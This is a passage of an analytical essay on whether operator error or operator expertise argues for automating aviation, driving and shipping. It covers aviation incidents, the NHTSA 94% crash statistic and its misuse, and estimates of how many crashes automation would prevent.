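# Human error and human expertise as reasons for or against automating complex operations

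## The two arguments and the terms they use

A complex operation is work in which many parts interact, conditions change and nobody can foresee every situation. Examples include flying an airliner, running a ship, treating patients and managing a power plant from its control room. The operator is the person who directly controls or supervises that work, such as a pilot, driver, watchkeeper or clinician. Engineers have been automating parts of the operator's work for decades, and much the same dispute has come up in one industry after another. People who want more automation tend to say that human error causes most accidents, while those who resist it tend to answer that skilled operators prevent many more accidents than they cause.

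### An airliner in cruise

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 205 people from Frankfurt to Seville was over Spain at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to use the lavatory. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot, now alone, had a seizure. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's air accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders.

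Within 46 seconds the co-pilot had inadvertently switched off one of the aircraft's seven flight-control computers, changed the mode of the weather radar and pushed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The aircraft rolled five degrees and its heading changed by two. The autopilot corrected both and kept following the planned route, including a turn about two minutes into the seizure. An air traffic controller called three times and got no answer. When the captain came back, he tried the door code up to five times, then the emergency code, before the co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand. The captain took control after the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes without a pilot supervising it. A doctor among the passengers suspected a heart condition, and the aircraft landed in Madrid some twenty minutes later with nobody hurt.

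This incident gives considerable support to the case for automation. One pilot was incapacitated without warning by an illness that a medical examination nine months earlier had not detected, and then interfered with the controls, while the automation kept the aircraft flying. But it kept flying towards Seville, the original destination. The captain had to notice that something was wrong, get through the door, weigh a doctor's guess, choose a different airport and ask for an ambulance.

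The autopilot also seems to have come close to disconnecting. According to CIAIAC, a pilot can disconnect it by pushing the pedals far enough, which takes between 450 and 500 newtons, and the co-pilot's push fell within that range. The commission found three other flights in European records on which a pilot suddenly collapsed and involuntarily moved the controls, and the autopilot disconnected on two of them. Both pilots were in the cockpit on all three flights, and the healthy one took over immediately. *Single Pilot Operations?*, a commentary on the Lufthansa flight by Malta's accident investigators, BAAI, credits the automation and the captain's training, which seems right.

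### The error argument

Written out in full, the argument for automating has three premises:

1. Operators' errors cause most accidents.
2. Automation removes those errors.
3. Automation does not add as many errors of its own.

If all of that holds, automating the operation makes it safer. Defant (2026) advocates this view in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, an article for the magazine *Skeptic*. He compares the mishaps of robotaxis with the 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024 and describes human driving as "not a gold standard". He asks whether the machine drives better than people do, not whether it drives perfectly: "The human driver is the control group." Human driving is therefore the benchmark, the performance against which he compares the machine.

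Because machines don't fall ill, tire or drink, advocates of automation usually count events such as seizures as human error, though strictly speaking they aren't errors. Hart (2021), in *Driverless Motor Vehicles*, lists fatigue, distraction and impairment among the human weaknesses that good automation could make up for. Hart, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also cites the familiar estimate that more than 90% of motor vehicle crashes involve driver error. A crash can involve driver error without being caused by it, and even a very high share shows only how much automation might improve safety, not whether it would.

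Automation also introduces errors. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched nose-down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from France's air accident investigators, says this probably happened during a switch between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. *NTSB Report* (2025), a copy of the American record, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people aboard. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computers' data. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers who are suing dispute that explanation, but neither account blames a pilot.

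Defant accepts that automated vehicles have "distinctive failure modes". He replies that a software update can correct thousands of vehicles at once, whereas a driver who passes a stopped school bus may learn nothing from it, and other drivers certainly won't. This is an advantage, but identical machines can share a fault as easily as a correction. The JetBlue event, for example, led to a worldwide grounding of the A320-family aircraft with the affected computers.

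### The expertise argument

The case for keeping operators also needs three premises:

1. Operators avert accidents that accident records miss.
2. Machines would not avert those accidents as well.
3. Operators can still avert them once automation has taken over the routine work.

An averted accident is one that would have happened had the operator not acted. It seldom enters the records because nothing crashed. In *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, Waites, head of flight safety at BALPA, the British pilots' union, treats human error as more a symptom of problems elsewhere in the system than a cause. Waites argues that, with only one accident for every 0.81 million flights between 2018 and 2022, the industry has more to learn from how pilots keep ordinary flights safe, often by dealing with malfunctions that never become news. Waites writes that taking pilots out of the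 cockpit would be "a backwards step that could adversely impact on flight safety". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, likewise told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency in 2025 that automation can add protection for two pilots but "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot in the flight deck".

Hart argues that a machine would do worse at this because designers cannot yet say what happens when the automation fails or, much more likely in his view, meets circumstances they did not anticipate. His example is the airliner that lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The pilots had never trained to glide an airliner, land one without power or land on water. Just before touchdown they tried to raise the nose to soften the impact, but a feature of the flight-control software, designed to damp an unwanted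 oscillation, stopped them from raising it as far as they wanted. The aircraft hit the water harder than they had intended. It's hard to blame the software's designers, who had little reason to imagine an airliner landing on a river.

The argument depends on its premise about routine work, which is easy to overlook. Most of the stories in favour of operators concern people who were already flying, steering or treating patients when the trouble began. Someone who has watched a reliable machine for six hours is in a different position. Hart himself writes that people are poor monitors, partly because they grow complacent when a system almost never fails. Pilots' past performance is therefore uncertain evidence of how they would perform with less and less to do.

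### Why both can be true

Operators can cause most of the accidents that happen and also prevent most of those that would otherwise happen, so human error and human expertise are compatible in at least this respect. The share attributed to error is calculated from accidents alone, while averted accidents come from a far larger and mostly unrecorded set of occasions when something could have gone wrong. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argues in *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* that a count of crashes cannot show how well people drive unless somebody also knows how often they could have crashed and didn't. One collision in a billion chances would indicate much worse driving than one in a trillion, but human error could account for 90% of collisions in either case.

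What a decision to automate needs is the net effect of the change:

*change in accidents = accidents that the machine's own faults add + accidents that operators used to avert and the machine does not − operator-caused accidents that the machine removes*

Suppose an operation has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them caused by operators' errors. Automation prevents 60 of the 80 and adds 15 through its own faults, so the total falls to 55 and the error argument looks sound. But suppose operators had also been catching hazards that the machine misses. If those hazards now cause another 50 accidents, the total is 105, slightly worse than before. If they cause only 20, the total is 75 and automation was a good idea.

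So the error argument has a gap, unless the machine's "errors of its own" include failing to rescue a situation it did not create. The expertise argument also has a gap, because operators might avert accidents that no machine could and still cause more deaths through their own mistakes than they prevent.

A further difficulty is that the existing figures come from people and machines working together, so they don't show how either would do alone. Hart notes that, apart from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators have not traced any US commercial aviation accident to a failure of automation. He adds in a footnote that nobody knows how many such failures pilots noticed in time, so the automation's good record may owe something to the pilots. The pilots' good record may likewise owe something to the automation. On the Lufthansa flight, a pilot's foot was on the rudder, and the autopilot prevented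 a worse event.

### What automation takes over

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A pilot's job contains many such functions, so some can be automated while others stay manual. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts these functions into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each class can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

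Here is how the four functions divided on the Lufthansa flight:

| Function | What the aircraft's systems did | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measured the force on the pedal and detected the switched-off computer | Find out that the co-pilot was ill |
| Analysing it | Identified the pedal input as inappropriate and set off a warning | Judge how serious the illness was |
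| Deciding | Selected the corrections that kept the aircraft on its route | Give up Seville for Madrid |
| Acting | Moved the control surfaces | Call the controllers, give first aid, take over the flight |

The system gathered and analyzed information well enough to issue warnings, but a person had to act on them, and the man there could not respond.

There are many steps between manual and automatic operation. When a decision is needed, a machine can list the options, recommend one, carry it out once the human agrees, carry it out unless the human objects in time, or carry it out and report afterwards. An A321 has no single level of automation. On autopilot, its small steering decisions are near the automatic end of this range, while the captain alone chose where to land, at least on that day.

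The same division of functions distinguishes three arrangements that people often confuse when they talk about automating a job. In *assisting*, the machine gathers information, analyses it or recommends an action, and the human decides and acts. In *supervising*, or supervisory control, the machine acts while a human monitors it and intervenes when needed, as in an ordinary cruise with both pilots awake. In *replacing*, or autonomous operation, the machine makes the moment-to-moment decisions and nobody expects a human to step in at once. The Lufthansa flight was in effect autonomous for about ten minutes, though nobody had designed it that way.

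Distinguishing between machines that assist people and machines that replace them makes some positions easier to understand. ALPA, which represents more than 80,000 airline pilots in the United States and Canada, is campaigning for mandatory cockpit equipment that warns crews of nearby traffic and against single-pilot airliners, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*. The two campaigns are consistent because the union wants machines to assist pilots without replacing any.

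Some proposals mix the arrangements. Aircraft manufacturers have suggested that on long flights one pilot could handle the cruise while the other sleeps, which EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied as extended minimum-crew operations. The pilot who stays awake would still supervise the autopilot, but no colleague would supervise the pilot, so automation would have to take over that checking as well. Parasuraman and colleagues warned of such changes when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In their model, a designer should judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on the performance of the people who remain, and only then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

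Cost and staffing are also reasons to reduce the number of pilots. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* (roughly, "Will single-pilot airliners become a reality?") lists savings on salaries and training among the attractions, along with a staff shortage that the pandemic made worse. It also describes a 1950s cockpit with a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, so cutting the crew has a long history. Pilots' unions and aircraft manufacturers both have a financial stake in the outcome, through jobs and sales. Because there is a commercial motive, advocates don't have to show that removing a pilot improves safety. As EASA frames the question, one-pilot cruise needs only to be as safe as flying with two. Such a proposal could succeed on cost even if the error argument were wrong, and proving that pilots make mistakes would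 not be enough to justify it.

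## What "caused by human error" means in accident statistics

The argument for automating driving because of human error usually starts from the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. That figure comes from a large and fairly careful US survey, but the agency that ran the survey never meant the figure as a count of causes.

### Where the 94% comes from

In 2005 the US Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to study the moments before car crashes. Its researchers listened to police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 details. NHTSA's report to Congress, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), explains the method. The famous percentage appears in the agency's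 statistical summary, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015).

The summary covers 5,470 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, a researcher worked out what the vehicle was doing beforehand, which event made the crash imminent, and the immediate reason for that event. NHTSA calls this immediate reason the "critical reason" and says it is often the last failure in the chain of events. Researchers normally chose only one per crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), to a vehicle in 2%, and to the road or the weather in 2%. They could not determine the critical reason in the rest.

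NHTSA then divided the crashes with a driver-related critical reason by type of error. The percentages here are shares of that group, not of all crashes:

| Type of error | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Failing to look, looking without seeing, distraction |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor steering |
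| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep, having a heart attack |
| Other | 8% | |

Some of these are errors only in a loose sense. In the 2008 report, heart attacks and other physical impairments account for 2.4% of the driver-related group, so a seizure like the Lufthansa co-pilot's would count as driver error if it happened at the wheel of a car. False assumptions about what another driver would do account for 4.5%, and some of those may be assumptions most drivers would make.

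NHTSA warned readers in the summary itself not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The 2008 report also acknowledges that choosing a single reason can be subjective. The critical reason was less likely to be assigned to vehicles because the researchers mostly inspected them from the outside, where they could see a bald tyre but would have missed many internal faults.

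The case descriptions in the 2008 report show how much depends on the choice of a single reason. In one, a woman driving a pickup truck in the rain tried to pass a minivan on a curve, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researcher listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but gave the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions". Another driver turned left across the path of a car that headlight glare had hidden from her, and the researcher attributed that crash to her misjudgement. Both choices are defensible, but it would also have been defensible to choose the tyres or the wet road in the first case and the glare in the second.

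Researchers noted at least one road-related factor, most often a wet or slick surface, for 16.3% of the vehicles they studied, and at least one adverse vehicle condition for 6.8%. They did not judge whether these factors had contributed to the crashes, so the figures can't replace the 2% shares. Still, the headline number omits much of what the researchers recorded. They chose road design as the critical reason in only three of the 5,471 crashes in the 2008 report (which includes one more crash than the later summary).

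### How a critical reason became a cause

In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Transportation, to which NHTSA belongs, issued new guidance on self-driving vehicles, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. In its opening message, Secretary Elaine Chao wrote that human error was "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes" and spoke of automation addressing the root cause. In *A Vision for Safety*, the speech that launched the guidance, Chao (2017) said that human error caused about 94% of serious crashes.

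To qualify for the survey, a crash had to bring out an ambulance crew and leave at least one car in need of towing, but it didn't have to be fatal or even especially serious. According to NHTSA's 2008 report, 48% of the drivers in these crashes had no injury and 0.8% died. So the department changed both the finding and the kind of crash it applied to.

Companies developing self-driving cars also used the number. Waymo (2017) wrote in its first safety report that 94% of US crashes "involve human error", which is closer to the survey than Chao's version. Waymo's *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), an application to test cars with nobody at the wheel, uses the phrase "human error or choice". General Motors went further, calling driver error "the primary cause of 94 percent of crashes" on its website. Waymo may have reconsidered using the figure, since the matching passage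 of its *Safety Report* (2020) gives the worldwide death toll without the percentage.

NHTSA ignored its own warning as well. Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* quotes the agency's web page on automated vehicles, which called the 94% a "critical and tragic fact". Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) found the claim in material from the transport departments of Ohio, Utah and Iowa and from their national association. Iowa's director of traffic and safety told Streetsblog that his agency was only "generalizing the results from this study".

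People have also used the figure to argue about vehicle inspections. A resident of Weston, Maine, urging state legislators to pass a bill, told them that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data showed that inspections make roads safer. But NHTSA did not inspect the vehicles in its survey in detail, so the 2% is poor evidence of what inspections might find.

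The best-known objection came from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the transport department should stop using the figure (Transport Topics, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). She worried mainly that blaming drivers "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the department. NHTSA promised to change the wording, and it removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's interview with Homendy, *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). The department then adopted a strategy based on the "safe system" approach, in which the people who design roads and vehicles are expected to allow for drivers' mistakes.

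Homendy told Streetsblog that road users' decisions account for some crashes, "but it ain't 94 percent", and did not offer a better number. She was right that the department had misused the survey, but that misuse doesn't show how far the true share lies below 94%, if a single true share exists. The Vice article goes too far when it describes the statistic as "made up". Trained researchers went to thousands of crashes and recorded what they thought had happened last. Other people then wrongly described that last event as the cause.

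Homendy did not think automation was exempt either. NASA's *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), a flyer for one of her lectures, calls human error inevitable and adds that automated systems "are not immune".

### One crash, told twice

Suppose the speed limit drops from 45 to 30 mph where a straight road enters a town, but a tree has grown over the sign and the lanes stay as wide as they were in the countryside. A driver carries on at 45. A second driver, who knows the limit, pulls out of a side street 45 metres ahead, leaving enough room for traffic doing 30, and the first car hits the second.

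This crash can be explained simply as driver error, because the first driver was speeding. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 59 metres from 45 mph. At the legal speed of 30 mph, the driver would have stopped with 12 metres to spare. Braking from 45 mph, the car was still travelling at about 31 mph when it hit. A crash researcher could record the cause as "too fast for conditions", or could pick the second driver and record "misjudgment of other's speed". Either way, the crash is counted in the 94%.

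The story about road design starts years earlier. The town lowered the limit but didn't narrow the lanes, so the road still looked suited to driving at 45, and nobody trimmed the tree. The second driver relied on a limit that the first couldn't see. Other drivers will make the same mistake, and fining this one won't prevent that. Homendy reasoned similarly after a car hit hers in Virginia. According to Strong Towns' *NTSB Chair After Car Crash*, the police and the tow-truck operators told her that there was a crash at that spot every week, which she took as a sign of "a problem with that road design".

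NHTSA's researchers didn't always blame the driver in cases like this. The 2008 report describes a real crash in which leaves and branches completely covered a stop sign. A woman who normally took another route home drove past it into the intersection and hit another car. She had also been thinking about an appointment that evening, but the researcher recorded the covered sign as the critical reason. So a researcher might well have blamed the covered sign in the imaginary town too.

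I doubt that the wide lanes would have, because

 they are there on every safe trip too. A researcher who arrives a few minutes after the crash finds a damaged car and a driver who admits to doing 45, but not the engineer who left the road alone when the limit changed. The psychologist James Reason called such things latent conditions: weaknesses in design, staffing, training or procedure that lie unnoticed until an operator's action exposes them. Because they come early in the chain, a count of last failures will usually miss them.

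Investigators also know the outcome, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. After a crash, driving past a side street at 45 looks reckless, although the same driver may have done it the day before without concern. For this reason, David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, has argued that "human error" is a label people attach after the fact, and that an investigation should start from it rather than stop there.

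In *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, a long attack on the 94% figure, Green uses the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between the "old view", that the system is safe until people make it unsafe, and the "new view", that human error itself results from circumstances and design. Green thinks the new view better fits many road accidents, but not all.

Green also asks what a driver has to do to avoid the label. The standard could be whatever is humanly possible, or only what a normal driver would be likely to do, and researchers using the first would count far more errors. Green suspects that NHTSA used the first, because he thinks the agency counted crashes in which the driver had the "last chance" to avoid a collision. This seems a little unfair, since NHTSA wrote of the last failure, not the last chance, and the 2008 report describes the critical event as one that makes a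 collision unavoidable "given reasonable driving skills". But the report gives no test for when a driver's failure to see something was reasonable, so researchers had to decide much of this themselves.

Partial automation makes the last-person problem worse. A driver who stops watching the road because the car has been steering itself has made a recognition error in the survey's terms. In 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, and found that overreliance on the automation had contributed, along with gaps in safety and oversight. Counting only the drivers' inattention would make these crashes look like a reason to automate more, even though the automation was part of the problem.

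### Ships and aircraft

In shipping, the share of accidents attributed to human error is usually given as 80%, and sometimes as a range of 75 to 96%. One account in the maritime literature attributes the 80% figure to a British research board in 1976. Wróbel (2021) looked for its source in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, a paper in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* whose title suggests that he considers the figure a myth. The range of 75 to 96% originally came with the qualification that human error causes these accidents "at least in part", which people often leave out when they repeat it.

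It's also unclear whose errors are being counted. Maritime writers use "human error", "human factor" and "human element" more or less interchangeably, and the last two can cover almost anything people do on a ship or in the office ashore. *New approach to maritime safety needed*, an opinion piece by Soma for the shipping press, accepts the 80% figure as well documented. It then says that many investigators traced recent disasters, including the losses of the *El Faro* and the *Costa Concordia*, to leadership or safety culture. Both can be true, because managers are human, but replacing the watchkeeper with a computer leaves the same managers in place.

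To decide whether to automate an operation, it would be useful to know what share of accidents depended on the people the machine would replace. *Human error in marine accidents* (Sánchez Beaskoetxea Gómez, Basterrechea Iribar and colleagues, 2021) is at least set up in this way. It reviews the NTSB's marine accident reports from 1975 to 2017 and distinguishes the crew's part in each accident from that of harbour pilots, companies and others.

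People also attribute most airline accidents to human error, and the same doubts apply. Green cites a 2009 study by Holden of 27 NTSB investigations, in 26 of which the board attributed causation to a human. He finds this ironic given Homendy's complaint about NHTSA, and suspects the NTSB of using the same last-chance standard. The count alone doesn't show whether it does, because an accident would be among the 26 even if the investigator had named the training, the cockpit design and the regulator as well as the pilot's mistake.

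### How much of the premise survives

The *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (1979) produced a very similar number long before NHTSA's survey. It found human errors and deficiencies to be a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93% of the crashes it examined, according to Smith's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, which collects such estimates. Smith also lists a British study from 1980 and an American study from 2001, with figures of 95% and 99% respectively.

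This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In its 2008 report, NHTSA called the Tri-Level Study seriously outdated and noted that it covered only one small part of the country. The studies also addressed different questions. Green quotes Shinar, one of the Tri-Level researchers, as later explaining that they had identified behaviour that, "had it been different, the accident would have been prevented". Shinar added that the researchers had never claimed to find the causes of accidents. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "definite or probable cause", unless a cause is anything without which the crash would not have happened.

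For the error argument, though, Shinar's question is better than NHTSA's. A crash can have several necessary conditions, and removing any one of them, including a driver's error, is enough to prevent it. In the imaginary town, a car with the speed limit stored in its map could have been going 30 and stopped in time, even with the tree still covering the sign. Trimming the tree might also have worked. Critics of the 94% sometimes overlook this and write as if finding a fault in the road cleared the driver.

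The shares for different remedies can therefore add up to more than 100%. Suppose that better driving would have prevented 94 crashes out of 100 and better roads would have prevented 40. At least 34 crashes must then be in both groups, since 94 + 40 − 100 = 34. A survey that allows only one reason per crash can't show this overlap, and it attributes nearly every crash to the driver, who is usually the last to act.

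Drivers do contribute to many crashes. Alongside the 94% claim, the U.S. Department of Transportation cited more than 10,000 deaths involving drink-driving and another 10,000 in which speeding was a key factor. In NHTSA's survey, 23% of fatigued drivers made at least one performance error, compared with 11% of other drivers. Distraction inside the car accounted for about 11% of the driver-related critical reasons. The survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so it probably missed many drunk and sleepy drivers. Even Green accepts that drivers cause "many and perhaps most" accidents.

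About 18% of the drivers in the survey were doing something besides driving, mostly talking to a passenger or on the phone. Without the same figure for drivers who didn't crash, nobody can tell how much the talking added to the risk. Like any collection of crashes, the survey also leaves out averted accidents.

The premise that operators' errors cause most accidents goes further than these statistics support. The weaker claim that different behaviour by a driver would have prevented most road crashes is much easier to defend, and it gives engineers a good reason to try automation. Smith calls the 90% claim a fine place to start a discussion of automated driving, but not to end it. For ships and aircraft, even the weaker claim needs more care, because the person who made the error may be someone the machine wouldn't replace.

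The US insurance industry's research institute expects automation to prevent far fewer crashes than these percentages suggest. To prevent a crash, a machine would have to behave differently from the driver at the critical moment. In the pickup truck on the wet curve, a computer might have kept to a lower speed, or it might have tried to pass the minivan on bald tyres, as the driver did.

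## Whether removing the operator removes the errors

Even if operators' errors caused most accidents, the error argument would hold only if automation also removed those errors and didn't add as many of its own.

### Adding up the accidents

Here is the earlier formula for the net effect of automation in a more detailed form:

*new accidents = N − phN + (1 − q)S + n*

The values in the table are invented.

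| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Accidents a year at present | 100 |
| h | Share of those accidents that involve operator error | 0.9 |
| p | Share of the operator-error accidents that automation prevents | 0.8 |
| S | Accidents a year that operators now avert | 1,000 |
| q | Share of the averted accidents that automation would also avert | 0.95 or 0.92 |
| n | Accidents of new kinds that automation adds | 10 |

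Operator error plays a part in 90 of the 100 accidents, and automation prevents 72 of those 90, which leaves 28 of the original 100. If the machine also averts 95% of the 1,000 accidents that operators used to avert, it misses 50. With the ten accidents of new kinds, the total is 88, so the operation is somewhat safer than before. If the machine averts only 92%, it misses 80 and the total is 118, so automation has made the operation less safe. Automation reduces the number of accidents only if the machine averts more than 93.8% of those that operators used to avert.

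The total depends so heavily on q because operators in this example avert ten accidents for every one that happens. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.92 adds 30 accidents. For p, the share of operator-error accidents that automation prevents, to have the same effect, it would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.47. But if operators averted only 100 accidents a year, the total would be 46 even with q at 0.92, and automating would be an easy decision. Averted accidents are hard to count, so two people can agree about the accident records and still disagree about whether to automate.

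The formula is crude because it counts minor and serious accidents equally. It also treats the ten accidents in which operator error played no part as unaffected by automation, although a machine that brakes sooner than a person might prevent some of them.

### Which errors a driverless car would avoid

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made an early attempt to estimate how many crashes automation would prevent. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains the method. The researchers went back to more than 5,000 crashes from the NHTSA survey that produced the 94% figure and sorted the drivers' errors into five groups:

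- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or a blocked view
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's speed
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast or following too closely
- execution, such as overcorrecting
- incapacitation, such as drunkenness, illness or sleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but made the same decisions about risk as people. Such cars would prevent the 23% of crashes that resulted from perception errors alone and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver, or about a third in total. To prevent most of the others, engineers would also have to program the cars to put safety before speed and convenience.

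A computer doesn't get distracted, but it can still drive too fast if its designers or passengers want to arrive sooner. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) attributes 61% of the crashes to poor driving decisions, broadly defined to include misjudging what other drivers meant to do. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* attributes 39% to planning errors, 23% to execution errors and 17% to prediction errors. These categories overlap because many drivers made more than one mistake.

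Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of driverless-car companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day IIHS published the study. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) objected to the assumption that the cars would take the same risks as human drivers. PAVE argued that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour to which IIHS attributed 38% of crashes. Adding those crashes to the 34% in early reports of the study gives 72%. PAVE also described the 34% as a share of road deaths, although IIHS had counted crashes.

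The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Jessica Cicchino, a co-author of the study, told Carrier Management (2020) that self-driving cars "won't deliver massive safety benefits" if developers ignore such errors. PAVE answered that its members would not ignore them. This is reasonable, but it is a promise about how companies will program their cars, and a company competing on journey times has a reason to program them to drive a little more boldly.

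Both estimates concern the product of p and h in the formula. PAVE's 72% happens to match the invented example, which gave 88 accidents with q at 0.95. With IIHS's 33% and everything else unchanged, the total is 127. Neither side estimated how many crashes drivers avert, and IIHS excluded new kinds of crash by assuming that nothing would malfunction. The forecast may still have been too pessimistic. Waymo's driverless cars have since had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of every kind, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

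### Where the errors go

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the automated system had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to avoid her. A human driver who did the same would have made errors of perception, prediction and execution. The NTSB later found that Uber's engineers had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, an omission that was a latent condition.

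Automation moves some errors from the operator to the engineers who design the system, the technicians who maintain it and the staff who help it remotely. These people have advantages over the operator, such as time to think and colleagues to check their work. But designers have to anticipate the situation, and remote staff see it only through cameras and sensors.

On ships, a single decision can involve many of these moves. In *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation*, Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth considered a cargo ship with nobody aboard and a control centre ashore for situations that the automation can't handle. They used a method, developed earlier with other researchers, that sorts accidents into three groups: today's accidents, which automation may remove; those that crews now avert; and those that the new technology would cause. The table applies this method to some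 of the changes they describe.

| Change | Accidents it may remove | Accidents people may no longer avert | Accidents it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crew aboard | Collisions due to fatigue, fires in galleys and cabins | Fires that a crew would have put out, faults that need inspection on the spot | Sensor and software failures |
| Control from shore | Mistakes by people who fear for their own safety | Emergencies that are hard to judge or control from a distance | Lost communications, cyberattacks |
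| Maintenance in port | Breakdowns that better equipment and spare systems prevent | Faults that crews now repair at sea | Unforeseen interactions between technical systems |

Automation may prevent some accidents that human operators cause. On a clear afternoon in August 2015, a cargo ship and a fuel barge collided off Scotland after converging for almost two hours. British investigators concluded that nobody on either vessel was keeping a proper lookout. A machine that tracked nearby ships and could change course by itself would very likely have prevented the collision.

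Taking the crew off a ship would also prevent most deaths at sea from occupational accidents, such as falls or blows from heavy objects, even if it prevented no collisions. These accidents caused 43% of the 683 deaths in the European records for 2012 to 2017 that Hoem and colleagues use.

In the same records, investigators classed 58% of 1,645 accidental events as human error, less than the 80% usually quoted for shipping, and 25% as equipment failure. A casualty can include several such events, so 58% isn't quite the same as h. But if h were 0.58 in the invented example, the total with q at 0.95 would be about 114 accidents instead of 88. Equipment failures could also matter more when nobody is aboard to repair anything, which is why Hoem and colleagues expect unmanned ships to need more reliable machinery and more backups.

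The researchers judge that autonomous ships could well be safer overall, but much depends on how well people ashore can prevent the accidents that crews now avert. They expect the absence of a crew by itself to make no difference to these accidents, since shore staff could intervene instead, but they expect the use of a control centre to lead to more of them, because a ship is harder to control from a distance. Both expectations are the researchers' own judgements, and they call their analysis "cursory and qualitative".

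Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, studied the people who would intervene. They chose ships controlled from shore with a crew still aboard, which they expect to arrive before unmanned ones. They divided collision avoidance into tasks and grouped these into gathering information, deciding and acting. They asked experts what could go wrong in each task, then combined the answers in a statistical model to rank the risks. They found that poor coordination between people and computers during decision-making was a pivotal problem, so they recommend clearer displays and controls.

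They point out that remote control may make errors rarer but introduce new kinds. The remote operator can't look out of the window or sense the ship's surroundings directly. The operator and the crew may each think the other is responsible, and an unclear handover can delay a decision. These worries are plausible, but such ships were still in sea trials, so the ranking relies more on expert opinion than on accident data.

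A remote worker has already made this kind of mistake on the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus.

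The robotaxi was right to stop, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi did, so ordinary drivers did not set a high standard that morning. Still, removing the driver had not removed human error from the car's decision, because a person in another state, viewing the street through the car's equipment, made the error.

### One fault in every vehicle

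A remote assistant's wrong answer affects one car, but a design error can affect every car or aircraft of the same type, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

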